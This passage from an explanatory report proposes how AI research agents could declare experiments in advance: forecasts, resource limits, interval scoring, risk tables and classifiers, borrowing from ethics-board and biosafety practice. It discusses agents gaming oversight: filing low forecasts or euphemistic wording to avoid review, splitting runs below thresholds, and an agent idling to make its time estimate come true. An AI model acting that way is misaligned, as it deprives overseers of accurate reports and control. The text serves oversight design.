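*Beyond Execution* (2026), which describes a system for reproducing published papers, has the template that software could check most easily. Its "experiment contract" is a structured text file that lists the datasets, the methods to compare, the expected scores with tolerances, the conditions for success and failure, and the budgets for computing and time. The same file guides the agent and the program that verifies its work. The expected score is the hard part to fill in for new research, because the agent has to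 forecast it rather than copy it from a published paper. The contract also lacks a risk category.

A laboratory could combine Vaccaro's precision about versions and earlier attempts, the if-then-because hypothesis, and the contract's file format. It would have to write the fields on access and risk itself.

### One run, one sweep or a whole series

An agent could file a declaration for each run, for a sweep (a set of runs that tries different settings), or for a series in which each experiment builds on the last. The choice affects how much people have to read and how much they can learn from the declarations.

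Filing a declaration for each run is exact but can produce too many declarations to manage. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, according to Kahn. Separate declarations can also hide the size of a project. If the curriculum agent filed 40 declarations of 12.8 GPU-hours each, a rule that sent experiments above 500 GPU-hours to a person would never apply, even though the total is 512 GPU-hours.

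A declaration for a long series of experiments can go out of date as the work changes. During Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, the researchers gave the agent access to scientific literature, raised the limit on model size and moved from small image collections to the much larger ImageNet-1K. A declaration from the first week would have described almost none of this.

As a middle option, an agent can file one declaration for each question it wants to answer. Tian and colleagues have published a record of a project in which researchers and AI agents worked together. It covers 482 runs in 12 studies, about 40 per study, with criteria registered in advance and failed hypotheses included. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote an entry before each experiment, giving the motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the budget. It ran roughly a hundred experiments, about ten a week,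 which produced few enough entries for one person to read.

A workable rule is that one declaration covers all runs with the same purpose, model, data, access and limits, and that the agent files again if any of these changes. Restarts after a crash need a separate rule. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), each agent gets up to three rounds of experiment, and repeating one to fix a typing error doesn't use up a round. That is fair to the agent, but the platform will still record two runs. A declaration could allow restarts with unchanged settings if their GPU-hours count towards the total and the agent labels them as restarts.

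Experiments that depend on earlier results can still have fixed plans. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes a series of experiments on when to abandon a coding agent's attempt and start again. An initial stage of 70 attempts compared different cut-off points, and a later stage of 60 tested the chosen one on new tasks. Each experiment built on the one before, but the researchers fixed its method, outcome and stopping rule before they saw new results. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the series equivalent to a single preregistered study. An agent that works this way should file a separate declaration for each stage and include the previous declaration's identifier, so that a reviewer can follow the series.

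One declaration is enough when the agent can write the decision rule in advance. In Vaccaro's example, researchers run a pilot test, then give the model more context if accuracy is below 20% or use harder questions if it is above 90%. The curriculum experiment has a similar rule, since the best order from stage 1 automatically goes into stage 2.

### Autoresearch and standing declarations

*Autoresearch* is a good case for letting one declaration cover many runs, because almost everything stays fixed between them. The agent edits a single file of training code (Karpathy, 2026). Each run trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU, and the agent keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The agent can complete about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight. A person writes the agent's standing instructions in a separate file, program.md.

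That file already contains part of what a declaration would. Kahn reports that it lists what the agent should do, what it must not change and when it should stop. *The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that researchers also publish an "objective sheet" with the metric, the exclusions, a hard computing budget and the stopping rules. It also recommends specifying in advance what must not get worse, since an overnight search could weaken a model's ability in less common languages for a small gain on an English test. It does not yet offer evidence that such documents improve review.

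An overnight declaration for autoresearch might read: "The agent may do up to 100 five-minute runs on one GPU. It may edit only train.py. The data and the scoring code stay fixed. The agent has no network access." This allows a little over eight GPU-hours of training. If the declaration also included a capability forecast and a risk category, a reviewer could approve all of the night's runs at once, and software could check each run against the same limits.

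A declaration for experiments on a small model should expire when the results are applied to a larger one. Karpathy's agent found 20 changes that sped up training, and when he applied them to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. He expects the leading laboratories to use swarms of agents to tune small models, then apply the best ideas to larger ones. Every move to a larger model changes the capability forecast and possibly the risk category, so it needs a new declaration even if the code is identical.

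### Experiments without a hypothesis

Autoresearch also raises a problem for declarations, because much research is exploratory and starts with no hypothesis beyond "something here might work". If the form requires a prediction, the agent will make one up, and the register will fill with predictions nobody believed.

An agent can omit the hypothesis from its declaration and instead state its search space, its budget and what is off limits. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, people define the settings that the agent may vary, the starting values and the score to improve. Software rejects any combination that the agent has already tried. A reviewer therefore knows every kind of experiment the agent could run, but not which ones it will run.

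A description of the search does little to reassure a reviewer when the search space is very wide. "Any edit to train.py", for example, allows the agent to write almost any program. The reviewer then has to rely more on the limits on model size, data, computing time and network access, so it matters more that the platform enforces them.

The missing hypothesis matters little for risk review, since a reviewer mainly wants to know what the runs could do and how capable the resulting model might be. The agent can still forecast the best result of the whole search, even if it can't say which variant will produce it. The hypothesis matters more for honest statistics, because the best result from a hundred attempts is only a lead to follow up. Vaccaro asks researchers to label exploratory work as such, and the agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* must record whether each of its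 claims is exploratory.

More worryingly, the form may change the research. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept a change only if it beat the best result so far, and it mostly proposed small, safe steps. They attribute most of this caution to the rule rather than the model, and they eventually had to instruct the agent to propose bold ideas. They studied one agent on one problem, so the finding is tentative. But if wide searches require longer forms and longer waits for approval, agents may well learn to propose narrow ones. A laboratory that wants exploration could offer a short form for it, with tight limits that the platform enforces.

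## Forecasting the capability effect and the resources

The expected capability effect is the hardest field to fill in, because researchers run an experiment when they don't know how it will turn out. Resources are easier to forecast, since the agent decides how many runs to start and how long each may last, but agents still misjudge how much time and how many tokens their work will take.

### Stating a forecast

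A checkable forecast specifies a measure, a central value and an interval, as in the curriculum agent's forecast of +3 points on the coding suite (80% interval −1 to +7). The central value should be a median, so that the result is equally likely to fall above or below it.

The agent can calculate how much of the interval's width comes from chance differences between runs. With eight runs for each order and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the measured gain will fall within about 1.3 points of the true gain four times in five. An interval from +2.5 to +3.5 would be too narrow even if the agent knew the true gain exactly. The rest of the width comes from the agent's uncertainty about the effect of an easy-to-hard order.

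An 80% interval can leave out the outcome that matters most to a risk reviewer. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of raising the score by 20 points and will otherwise change almost nothing. An accurate 80% interval for the change would sit close to zero and exclude the 20-point gain. A laboratory could also ask for the probability that the score will pass a stated level, such as the 52 points at which the curriculum experiment pauses.

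### Can language models predict experimental results?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell which of two research ideas will work better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training, and judged the better idea to be the one that won on more benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the main model's training data ended.

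Wen and colleagues asked models about each pair of ideas twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing, even with a tool that searched earlier papers. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, which rose to 77% after further training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Five experts spent about nine minutes each on every pair, and their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. With so few pairs, the size of the gap is quite uncertain. The human figure rose to 60% when the researchers picked the best expert on each topic after the fact. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have seen, the system got 21 right, a score that random guessing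 would match or beat about one time in twelve.

Later work supports this. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 comparisons between solutions to machine-learning tasks. Models given a verified analysis of the data picked the better solution 61.5% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to predict which research ideas will succeed matched or beat frontier models.

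All three studies are about predicting which option will do better, but a declaration also needs to predict by how much. An agent might be sure that easy-to-hard order will beat random order and still have no idea whether the difference will be 1 point or 15.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a task much closer to filling in the capability field, because its models forecast the size of the gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, from training small models to speeding up finished ones. Claude Opus 5 read a description of each setting and each proposed change, then forecast the result. Without past records, its forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains across five settings, where 1 means the forecasts put the experiments in exactly the right order and 0 means there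 is no relation. With records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

The size of the errors is more useful for a declaration. One of the settings used reinforcement learning to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at coding, and each experiment used about 400 GPU-hours on average. The forecasts missed the measured gain by an average of 6.0 percentage points without past records and 4.2 points with 34 of them. If these smaller errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval has to extend about 6.7 points on either side of the forecast. The invented interval in the curriculum example extends only 4 points. This doesn't prove that interval wrong, because the two experiments differ in method and test, but a reviewer could fairly ask why the agent was so confident.

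Past records improved forecasts more than extra reasoning did. In the setting that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Agents should therefore be able to read earlier declarations and their results, including failures, before they forecast.

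Records from other settings are less reliable. They improved the order of the forecasts in all five settings where Wang and colleagues tried them, but they reduced the average error only slightly, and in one setting they increased it. The quality of a forecast also depends on how well the agent knows the baseline. A simple statistical method predicted a gain from a variant of an optimiser called Muon, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the model already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Claude, without any records, predicted the loss almost exactly.

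Wang and colleagues asked for single numbers, not intervals, and did not compare the models with human researchers. Their averages also give little information about rare, very large gains, which a safety reviewer most wants to know about in advance.

### Time, tokens and computing cost

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes.

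| Agent | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, whereas Sol overestimated. Its forecasts were fairly consistently about three times the true figure, so software could remove much of the error by dividing them by three.

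Comparing tasks doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that models did no better than chance at choosing the slower of two tasks when a task's apparent complexity was a poor guide to how long it took. The paper points out that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time.

Forecasts of token use have the opposite bias. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents inspected a software problem and predicted their token use before they started on it. All the models underestimated, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Much of the variation may be impossible to predict, because the same agent can use very different amounts on the same problem. The largest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Human experts'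 difficulty ratings also predicted token use only weakly.

These studies mostly concern the agent's own work, not the training runs it starts. An agent can calculate the compute for a training run much more directly. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one curriculum run, with 7 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This takes about 9 GPU-hours if each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second (an illustrative figure). The declared limit of 12.8 GPU-hours leaves some room for loading the model and running the tests.

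The form should include both the agent's expected resource use and a maximum. An agent that can give only one number will choose a high one to avoid being cut off, and the unused allowance could then cover undeclared runs. The platform can enforce the maximum and score the estimate against actual use.

One drawback of scoring resource forecasts is that an agent can make them come true. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set time, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. A laboratory that rewarded accurate estimates of running time might encourage agents to leave GPUs idle until the estimated time had passed.

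### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines the width of an interval with a penalty for missing. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasting, applies it to 80% intervals for investment returns. For an interval from *L* to *U*, the score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, and lower scores are better. An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each point by which the result misses the interval adds 10 to the score. In the curriculum experiment, the interval from −1 to +7 is 8 points wide, so any result inside it scores 8. A gain of 11 points is 4 points above the top, so it scores 8 + 10 × 4 = 48.

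With this penalty, an agent does best on average by reporting its honest 80% interval. Raising the top of the interval by one point always adds 1 point for width, and it removes 10 points of penalty if the result lands beyond the new top. The change therefore helps on average only if the agent thinks such a result has more than a 10% chance. The same holds at the bottom, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

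Counting how often results fall inside the interval would be simpler, but *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes that an infinitely wide interval would then get perfect marks. The interval score can also show when a forecaster's intervals are too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own 90% intervals for token use with intervals from a statistical model adjusted on separate tasks. The intervals that agents gave before starting work contained only 52.7% of outcomes. The statistical model's intervals were about twice as wide and contained 82%, and their average interval score, where lower is better, was less than half that of the agents' intervals.

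Scores on different measures can't be added directly, because an error of 50 GPU-hours would outweigh an error of 5 points on a test. QuantSightBench takes logarithms first, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two gets the same penalty at any scale. That suits GPU-hours and tokens but not capability gains, which can be negative. For gains, a laboratory could divide each score by the score of a simple baseline forecast, such as the range of results from earlier experiments of the same kind.

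### Judging a forecaster over many declarations

A score of 48 tells a reviewer little about the agent's honesty, because honest 80% intervals miss one time in five. Ten declarations aren't enough either. A perfectly calibrated agent would get six or fewer results inside its intervals about one time in eight. With 100 declarations, it should get about 80 inside, and anything between 72 and 88 is unremarkable. (Forty near-identical experiments count for much less than forty separate ones, since one mistaken belief can spoil all the forecasts together.)

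The surprising result may still matter a great deal. With a gain of 11 points over random order, the model would score about 53, above the level at which the curriculum experiment pauses. The laboratory should find out why the gain occurred, even if the agent's forecasting record is excellent.

Poor calibration seems to be common, and asking for a higher confidence level may not fix it. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested small commercial models on numerical estimates and asked for intervals at levels from 90% to 99.8%. At every level, too few correct answers fell inside the intervals, and the share barely rose as the requested level did. Correcting the intervals from past results is probably better. Software could find the margin that would have brought 80 of an agent's last 100 results inside its intervals, then extend both ends of its next interval by that margin. The laboratory would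 have to restart the count with each new model.

### Very wide intervals and low forecasts

An agent might file a very wide interval to avoid ever being wrong, or a low forecast to avoid review of its experiment. The interval score penalises both. The figures below are illustrative and assume the agent actually believes that possible results follow a bell curve centred on +3, with an 80% chance of a result between −1 and +7.

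| Interval filed | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| −1 to +7 (honest) | 11 |
| +2 to +4 (too narrow) | 18 |
| −10 to +16 (too wide) | 26 |
| −3 to +1 (too low) | 29 |

These penalties deter an agent only if a bad score has consequences for it. If the laboratory rewards finished experiments and ignores the scores, the agent still does better by filing a low forecast that saves a day's wait. The score also arrives after the run, when a dangerous model may already exist.

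An agent could forecast well on average and still deceive reviewers about the experiments that most need human review. Suppose it forecasts honestly in 95 declarations and files low intervals in the five that a person would otherwise have read. If all five results land above the interval, the share of results inside drops only from about 80% to 76%, which looks like chance. The direction of the misses is a clearer sign, because results miss honest intervals equally often on both sides, and an excess of misses above the interval suggests low forecasts. Reviewers should look separately at forecasts just below the level for human review, where an agent is most tempted to forecast low.

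Wide intervals are easier to handle than low forecasts. If the laboratory uses the top of the interval instead of its centre to decide which experiments to review, a wide interval makes review more likely. Low forecasts need an independent check. A second model, with access to past records but no stake in the experiment, could make its own forecast, much as Claude did for Wang and colleagues. A large gap between the two forecasts would be a reason for human review. However, the two models might make the same mistakes, particularly if one company trained both.

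### Halting when the result is a surprise

Forecasts can also be useful while an experiment is running. In expectation-observation checking, an agent writes down what it expects to see after each step and halts when the feedback differs. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, built a version for agents that do simulated household and science tasks. The agent plans up to five actions at once and writes an expected outcome for each, such as "You move the glass cup to the oven." Software compares each expectation with what happened, and if they match, the agent takes the next action. Otherwise, it discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one.

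Agents with this check used 29–35% fewer tokens on average than agents that planned one action at a time, and succeeded about as often. Agents that planned in batches without the check used even fewer tokens but did worse.

Zhu and colleagues exempt actions that seek information, such as examining an object, because nobody can predict what they will reveal. That is a serious limit for research, where most experiments are run to find something out, though much about an experiment is still predictable. The curriculum agent, for example, expects random order to score about 42 and each run to finish within 96 minutes. If random order scores 60, something is wrong with the data or the test, and the remaining runs would waste computing time.

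A laboratory would have to choose these expectations carefully. In the text-based tasks, about a third of the checked outcomes didn't match expectations, and people couldn't keep up if they had to respond to every mismatch. Most mismatches could send the agent back to its plan, while a few, such as an unexpectedly high capability score, could stop the experiment until a person responds. Zhu and colleagues also warn that outcomes can match expectations even when the strategy is wrong, and that a match doesn't prevent an irreversible error.

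The method relies on agents responding sensibly to surprises, and there is evidence that many don't. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, including chemical analysis, molecular simulation and machine learning. In 68% of the traces (the records of an agent's steps), the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. In 71% it never updated a belief. Only 26% showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it.

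Some traces may have contained nothing to refute, so the last figure doesn't mean that agents ignored three-quarters of refutations. The three models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the steps in the traces, which is another reason for caution. Still, agents ignored evidence in 60% of traces even on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses, where using evidence matters most.

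It is unclear how much a better form would help. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in task success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, and they doubt that changing this software can repair the failures. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) is more encouraging. Its agents explicitly revised their beliefs under a protocol that required them to record an initial belief, the evidence and a final belief for each hypothesis, but not when they only planned their work.

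An agent may write down a revised belief but not act on it. A register of declarations makes this easy to check, because the agent has to forecast again. If easy-to-hard order gains 11 points and the agent's next declaration on the same question still predicts a gain of 3, with no explanation, the agent has probably ignored the result.

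## Assigning a risk category

The risk category determines how much review an experiment gets. Even a careful forecast is of little use if, because of its category, the declaration never reaches a reviewer who would have recognized the danger. Universities and research funders have sorted proposals by risk for decades, and their experience is relevant to choosing the criteria and deciding which people or software should apply them.

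### Ethics boards and biosafety committees

In the United States, institutional review boards approve research on human participants, and federal rules sort studies into three groups. A study is exempt if it fits one of several listed types, such as an anonymous survey. It qualifies for expedited review if its type is on a second list and it poses no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no greater or more likely than in daily life or a routine medical examination. Everything else goes to the full board, which votes at a meeting. In an expedited review, the chair or an experienced member can approve a study but can't reject it, so doubtful cases go to the full board.

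Researchers usually propose the category for their own study. Federal guidance advises institutions not to let researchers decide alone that their study is exempt, because they have an interest in the answer.

Boards don't apply these categories consistently. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, describe seeking approval at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs for one observational study, which they had designed to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 required full review. One exempted it, although it didn't qualify, and one rejected it as too risky. Most of the errors were on the cautious side, which wastes time but doesn't endanger anyone. Still, "minimal risk" leaves much more to the judgment of whoever applies it than a criterion like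 "the agent has no network access" does.

Institutional biosafety committees oversee laboratory work with genetically modified organisms. Researchers register their projects, and the assessment starts from the organism's risk group, which runs from 1 (no disease in healthy adults) to 4 (serious or fatal disease, usually with no treatment). Under current guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), some experiments need the committee's approval before they start, others can start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and the safest are exempt.

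NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy is still a draft. A comparison that NIH (2026) published alongside it describes two changes that are relevant to AI laboratories:

- One committee member could approve certain listed classes of low-risk experiment on the committee's behalf. The current guidelines don't allow this.
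- Committees could lower the containment level for organisms in risk group 2 without asking NIH. For groups 3 and 4, NIH would still have to approve the first request.

The draft requires approval from a higher authority to relax precautions when the organism is more dangerous. A laboratory could apply the same principle to its agents by letting them raise their own risk category but not lower it.

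### US policy on dual-use biology

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with pandemic potential. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The ban covers experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

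The policy also has a category for "potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of those outcomes. An agency can fund such an experiment only after an independent body concludes that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind. An outcome counts as a potential result only if experts think it has more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

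The lead researcher attests to the risk category in writing, the institution certifies the attestation, and the funding agency checks it again. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers declared their work outside the risky categories. A researcher who deliberately makes a false declaration can lose access to federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

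The system is not yet fully in place. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, but they appear to have issued none by then. Another part of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance. An earlier suspension of potential gain-of-function projects continues until the guidance and the review process exist. It affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

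The new US government policy on dangerous gain-of-function (GOF) research judges risk case by case instead of relying on a fixed list. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes its treatment of grey areas because no list can cover everything biologists might do. But Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, warning that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Researchers may not be able to tell in advance whether their experiment breaks the rules. AI laboratories face the same choice, since a fixed list will miss new hazards and reviewers will disagree about what a broad definition covers. A laboratory could use a list for most experiments and let anyone refer an unlisted concern to a person.

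### Rating an agent, a change or an experiment

Most existing methods for rating AI risk apply to something other than an experiment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates whole agents, scoring each from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the ways data can leave the system, and harm that accumulates over time. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, as does full autonomy. In the paper's illustrative scoring, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but is placed in the top tier because it handles regulated data.

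Under this rule, eleven good scores can't offset a dangerous one, but agents tend to cluster in the higher tiers. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four land in the top tier and none in the lowest, not even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types. The framework also calculates an average, but this has no effect on the tier, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the lowest tier.

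ARC would put most research agents in the top tier because they work with little supervision. That may be a good reason to restrict what they can do, but it doesn't help anyone choose between their experiments. The same agent might reorder training data in one experiment and train a model to break into computers in the next, and its rating would be the same for both.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, rate a change to an agent already in use. In their main example, a second model scores each action for risk, and a software gate can block actions with high scores. They ask how much one can learn about a stricter gate from the agent's old logs before installing it.

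How much logs can show about a gate's effect depends on what happens after the gate blocks an action. If the gate ends the task, the logs show most of the effect, because everything up to that point would have happened anyway. But they must record when any harm occurred, or nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. Without this detail, the highest level of harm that Zhao and colleagues couldn't rule out was up to 2.5 times higher. If the gate lets the agent try again, the agent does things that never appear in the logs. A log of 7,200 attempts was not enough to decide whether to approve either of two such gates. Zhao and colleagues then reran only the blocked attempts from saved states, which led to the same decisions as live tests with half the agent calls.

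An experiment that trains a new model has no logs of that model to replay, so its category has to depend on what the experiment will change and on the forecast of what the model will be able to do. The results from AGENT-RISK are useful when the experiment changes a safeguard. A laboratory can learn much more from its logs about a rule that only stops agents sooner than about one that lets them continue.

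### A decision table for AI experiments

The table below is an illustration and not any laboratory's practice. An experiment's risk category is the highest level it receives in any row, as in ARC. A missing answer counts as medium until somebody supplies it.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability domain | Ordinary skills, including general coding | Skills close to a listed hazard, such as finding software bugs | A listed hazard, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens |
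| Model size and access | Small model, forecast to stay well below the laboratory's current models; only this experiment can use it | Forecast to come close to current models, or other experiments can use it | Frontier model, or people outside the laboratory can use it |
| Safeguards and monitoring | No change | A change that only stops agents sooner | Any other change |
| Network access | None, and the platform enforces this | Read-only access to approved sites | Open internet, or any way to send data out |
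| Training on agent-generated data | None | Yes, after a check by a person or a separate model | Yes, unchecked, or to train a monitor |
| Reversibility | Deleting the experiment's files undoes everything | Later work will depend on the results | Effects outside the laboratory, or effects that nobody can undo |

Model size appears alongside the forecast because parameter count alone is a poor guide to risk. A small model that does one dangerous thing well may pose more risk than a large one that does nothing unusual. The table includes a row on agent-generated data because a model can pick up faults from the agent whose output it learns from. This is most serious if the new model will monitor agents, since those agents would have helped train their own monitor.

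The curriculum experiment is rated low risk in five rows. It trains general coding, and the top of its forecast interval is 7 points above random order, or about 49 on the coding suite, where the laboratory's current models score above 70. It changes only the order of the examples, so the safeguards stay as they are. It has no network access, provided the platform enforces this, and it writes only to its own folder.

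The declaration names the dataset, code-mix v3, and rules out security exploits, but it doesn't specify whether AI agents wrote any of the code. The experiment is therefore medium risk for now, although the agent declared it low. If the laboratory's records show that people wrote all of the code, the category drops to low. A form with a separate entry for the source of the data would have settled this.

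A small change to the experiment can change its category a lot. If the agent replaced code-mix v3 with a collection of working exploits, the category would be high, even though the model and the 512 GPU-hours would be the same. The table leaves out computing time because an experiment that uses little of it can still be dangerous. A laboratory may want a separate limit on computing time to control cost.

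If the table put most experiments in the high category, as ARC does with agents, it wouldn't help people decide what to read. A laboratory should try the table on a few hundred old experiments before relying on it.

### The agent, fixed rules or a separate classifier

The agent knows its plan best, so the easiest option is to let it assign the category. But it has the same conflict of interest as a researcher who declares his own study exempt, because a low category gets its experiment started sooner. US biology policy backs up the researcher's attestation with the threat of a five-year funding ban, which would not deter an agent. Audits would still work, and a laboratory could regularly have someone check a random sample of the experiments that agents rated low.

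Software can apply a decision table to the fields of a declaration with very little computation. The same fields always produce the same answer, and anyone can see which row produced it. But the software can't check whether the fields are true or recognise a hazard that isn't in the table. An agent that knows the rules could also learn to word its declarations to get a lower risk category. For example, the table above rates "find software bugs" as medium risk, but the agent could describe the same work as "improve code quality".

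A separate classifier, usually another language model, can read the purpose and the code and might detect that both describe the same work. The best evidence on such classifiers comes from AI systems that do natural science. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of such a system with built-in safety checks. It screens each request before research begins and labels it "pass", "warning" or "reject". A "warning" means the research is risky but still worth exploring. Other checks monitor the discussion between agents, the use of laboratory tools (all simulated) and the finished paper.

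Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 240 risky research tasks in six fields, plus 120 tasks that test the safe use of 30 scientific tools. Some requests are openly malicious, some conceal a harmful aim, and others come from well-meaning users who haven't noticed the danger. They report that SafeScientist improved safety by 35% over AI scientists without such checks.

Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, extended SafeScientist because its checks worked separately. If the first check noticed a danger, the later ones never found out about it. SciTrace has five levels, from "safe" to "block", and passes its warnings from each stage of the research to the next. Before the agent uses a tool, another check considers the request together with everything the agent has already done. It can allow the action, block it or suggest a safer alternative. Swaminathan and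 colleagues tested both systems with four language models:

| Measure | No safety checks | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 0–2% | 85–90% | 92–95% |
| Safe tool calls | 38.5–45.5% | 76.3–81.2% | 91.2–94.7% |

SciTrace's lead was larger on adversarial requests, where its rejection rate averaged 24.7 percentage points higher than SafeScientist's. This matters for declarations because an agent trying to get a low risk category may also disguise its purpose.

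These results show that a classifier can recognise many dangerous requests, but they don't measure how often it flags harmless ones. All the research tasks in the benchmark are risky, so a system that rejected everything would get a perfect rejection rate. Most of a laboratory's experiments are harmless, so even a modest rate of false alarms could produce more work than people can handle. SafeScientist and SciTrace screen scientific requests, such as those for hazardous chemistry, and sequences of tool use, but nobody has shown that they would recognise a dangerous AI-development experiment.

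SciTrace uses the same language model for the safety checks as for the research. Swaminathan and colleagues do this to avoid a mismatch between the two, but the checker may then miss whatever the agent misses. A laboratory would do better to use a different model, ideally one that assigns a category before seeing the agent's choice.

The three ways of assigning a category work best together. The fixed rules can set a minimum category, which the agent or the classifier may raise. Only a person may lower the category, and they should record the reason. An agent then gains nothing by declaring a low category, and a classifier that misses a hazard does no harm if the rules cover it. A hazard that isn't in the rules can still get through if both the agent and the classifier miss it.

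### Harmless alone but not together

A classifier that assesses one experiment at a time can approve every part of a dangerous project. Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of an agent that downloads a pathogen's genome and then searches databases of antibiotic resistance. Biologists do both for good reasons, but the combination may indicate an attempt to make a pathogen resistant to treatment. SciTrace caught 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that checks on single steps missed.

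Most of this improvement came from checking each tool call against the full history. Swaminathan and colleagues tested the two main parts of SciTrace separately with one of the four language models. The history check alone raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 89.7%, while passing warnings between stages alone raised it only to 79.2%. Using both raised it to 92.5%.

This is probably because SciTrace doesn't add up its warnings. Its overall risk level is that of the most serious warning, raised one level if certain kinds of danger, such as dual-use research and hazardous synthesis, occur together. Ten low-risk warnings without such a combination still count as low risk. This works for a single alarming discovery but not for a danger that builds up gradually.

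An agent might train one small model to make programs crash and another to work out what caused each crash, then teach a planning agent to use both. Each experiment is ordinary software testing and would be medium risk at most in the decision table. Together, the three systems could do much of the work of finding exploitable vulnerabilities.

To catch this, a classifier should process each new declaration together with the earlier ones from the same project and assess what someone could do with the combined results. It also needs a list of the models and datasets the experiment uses. If the third declaration lists the two earlier models as inputs, software can find the connection even when the stated purposes have nothing in common. When a case goes to a human reviewer, they should see the whole chain of experiments.

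### Splitting work into smaller filings

Any threshold gives agents a reason to stay just below it. The curriculum agent, for example, could avoid a review threshold of 500 GPU-hours by filing its 40 runs separately. An agent trained to finish work quickly may learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone, if small experiments start at once and large ones wait until the next day.

Thresholds on capability have the same weakness. Suppose a person reviews any experiment with a forecast gain of more than 5 points. An agent runs ten experiments, each starting from the model the last one produced, and correctly forecasts a gain of 3 points every time. None of the experiments needs review, but the score rises from 42 to 72, which may be higher than the scores of the laboratory's best models. Small improvements do add up in practice, as with the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found.

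The remedy is to keep totals for each project and compare these with the threshold. Different fields need different kinds of total:

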